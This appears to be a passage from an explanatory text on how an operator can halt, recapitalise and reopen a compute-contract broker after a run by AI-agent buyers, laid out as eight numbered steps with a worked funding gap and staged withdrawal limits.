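A broker that reopens unchanged after eight refunds is worse off than before the run, because the next refund will make it insolvent. Waiting improves its position only if the contracts mature in the meantime. Buyers may also need better conditions to return than they needed to stay before the run, an effect called hysteresis.

1. **Say what has stopped and for how long.** The notice should give the reason for the halt, list what still works, and name the time of the next decision. Agents need it in a form they can read as data, and principals in plain language.
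2. **Remove the cause.** This may mean correcting a false report, disconnecting a faulty data feed or suspending agents that use one version of a model. If the operator can't find a cause, it should say so and keep stricter limits for longer.
3. **Check what the broker owns and owes.** Someone independent should confirm the contracts with the companies that supply the computing, and the balances with the wallet platform. The check has to cover brokers with similar contracts too.
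4. **Sort the brokers into three groups.** Some could repay everyone even in a fire sale. Some are solvent but need support. The rest are insolvent, and they should stay closed and share out what is left in proportion to balances.
5. **Arrange the money before announcing the results.** After eight refunds, the broker's remaining contracts would raise 5.939 units in a fire sale, and its seven buyers could demand seven. New capital of 1.061 units would close the gap, and then no buyer would lose by staying.
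6. **Publish the results for every broker at once.** Each should show the size of any gap and who has filled it. A list that names only the healthy brokers would identify the others anyway.
7. **Reset the agents.** An agent may have put the broker on a blocked list or lowered its score during the run, and the hot stove effect could make that permanent. Principals should review these records, and the operator can invite small test purchases first.
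8. **Reopen in stages, strongest brokers first.** Requests that arrive on the first day should all count as simultaneous, so that a faster agent gains nothing. Each buyer might withdraw up to a quarter of its balance at first, then half, then all of it, on dates announced in advance.

Before the last step, the operator can simulate the reopening with the agents that are about to return, using the actual announcement and the broker's new figures. If the simulated buyers still leave, the broker needs more capital or a slower schedule. The operator should extend the halt only long enough to arrange one of these, because each extra day harms buyers that need their money.
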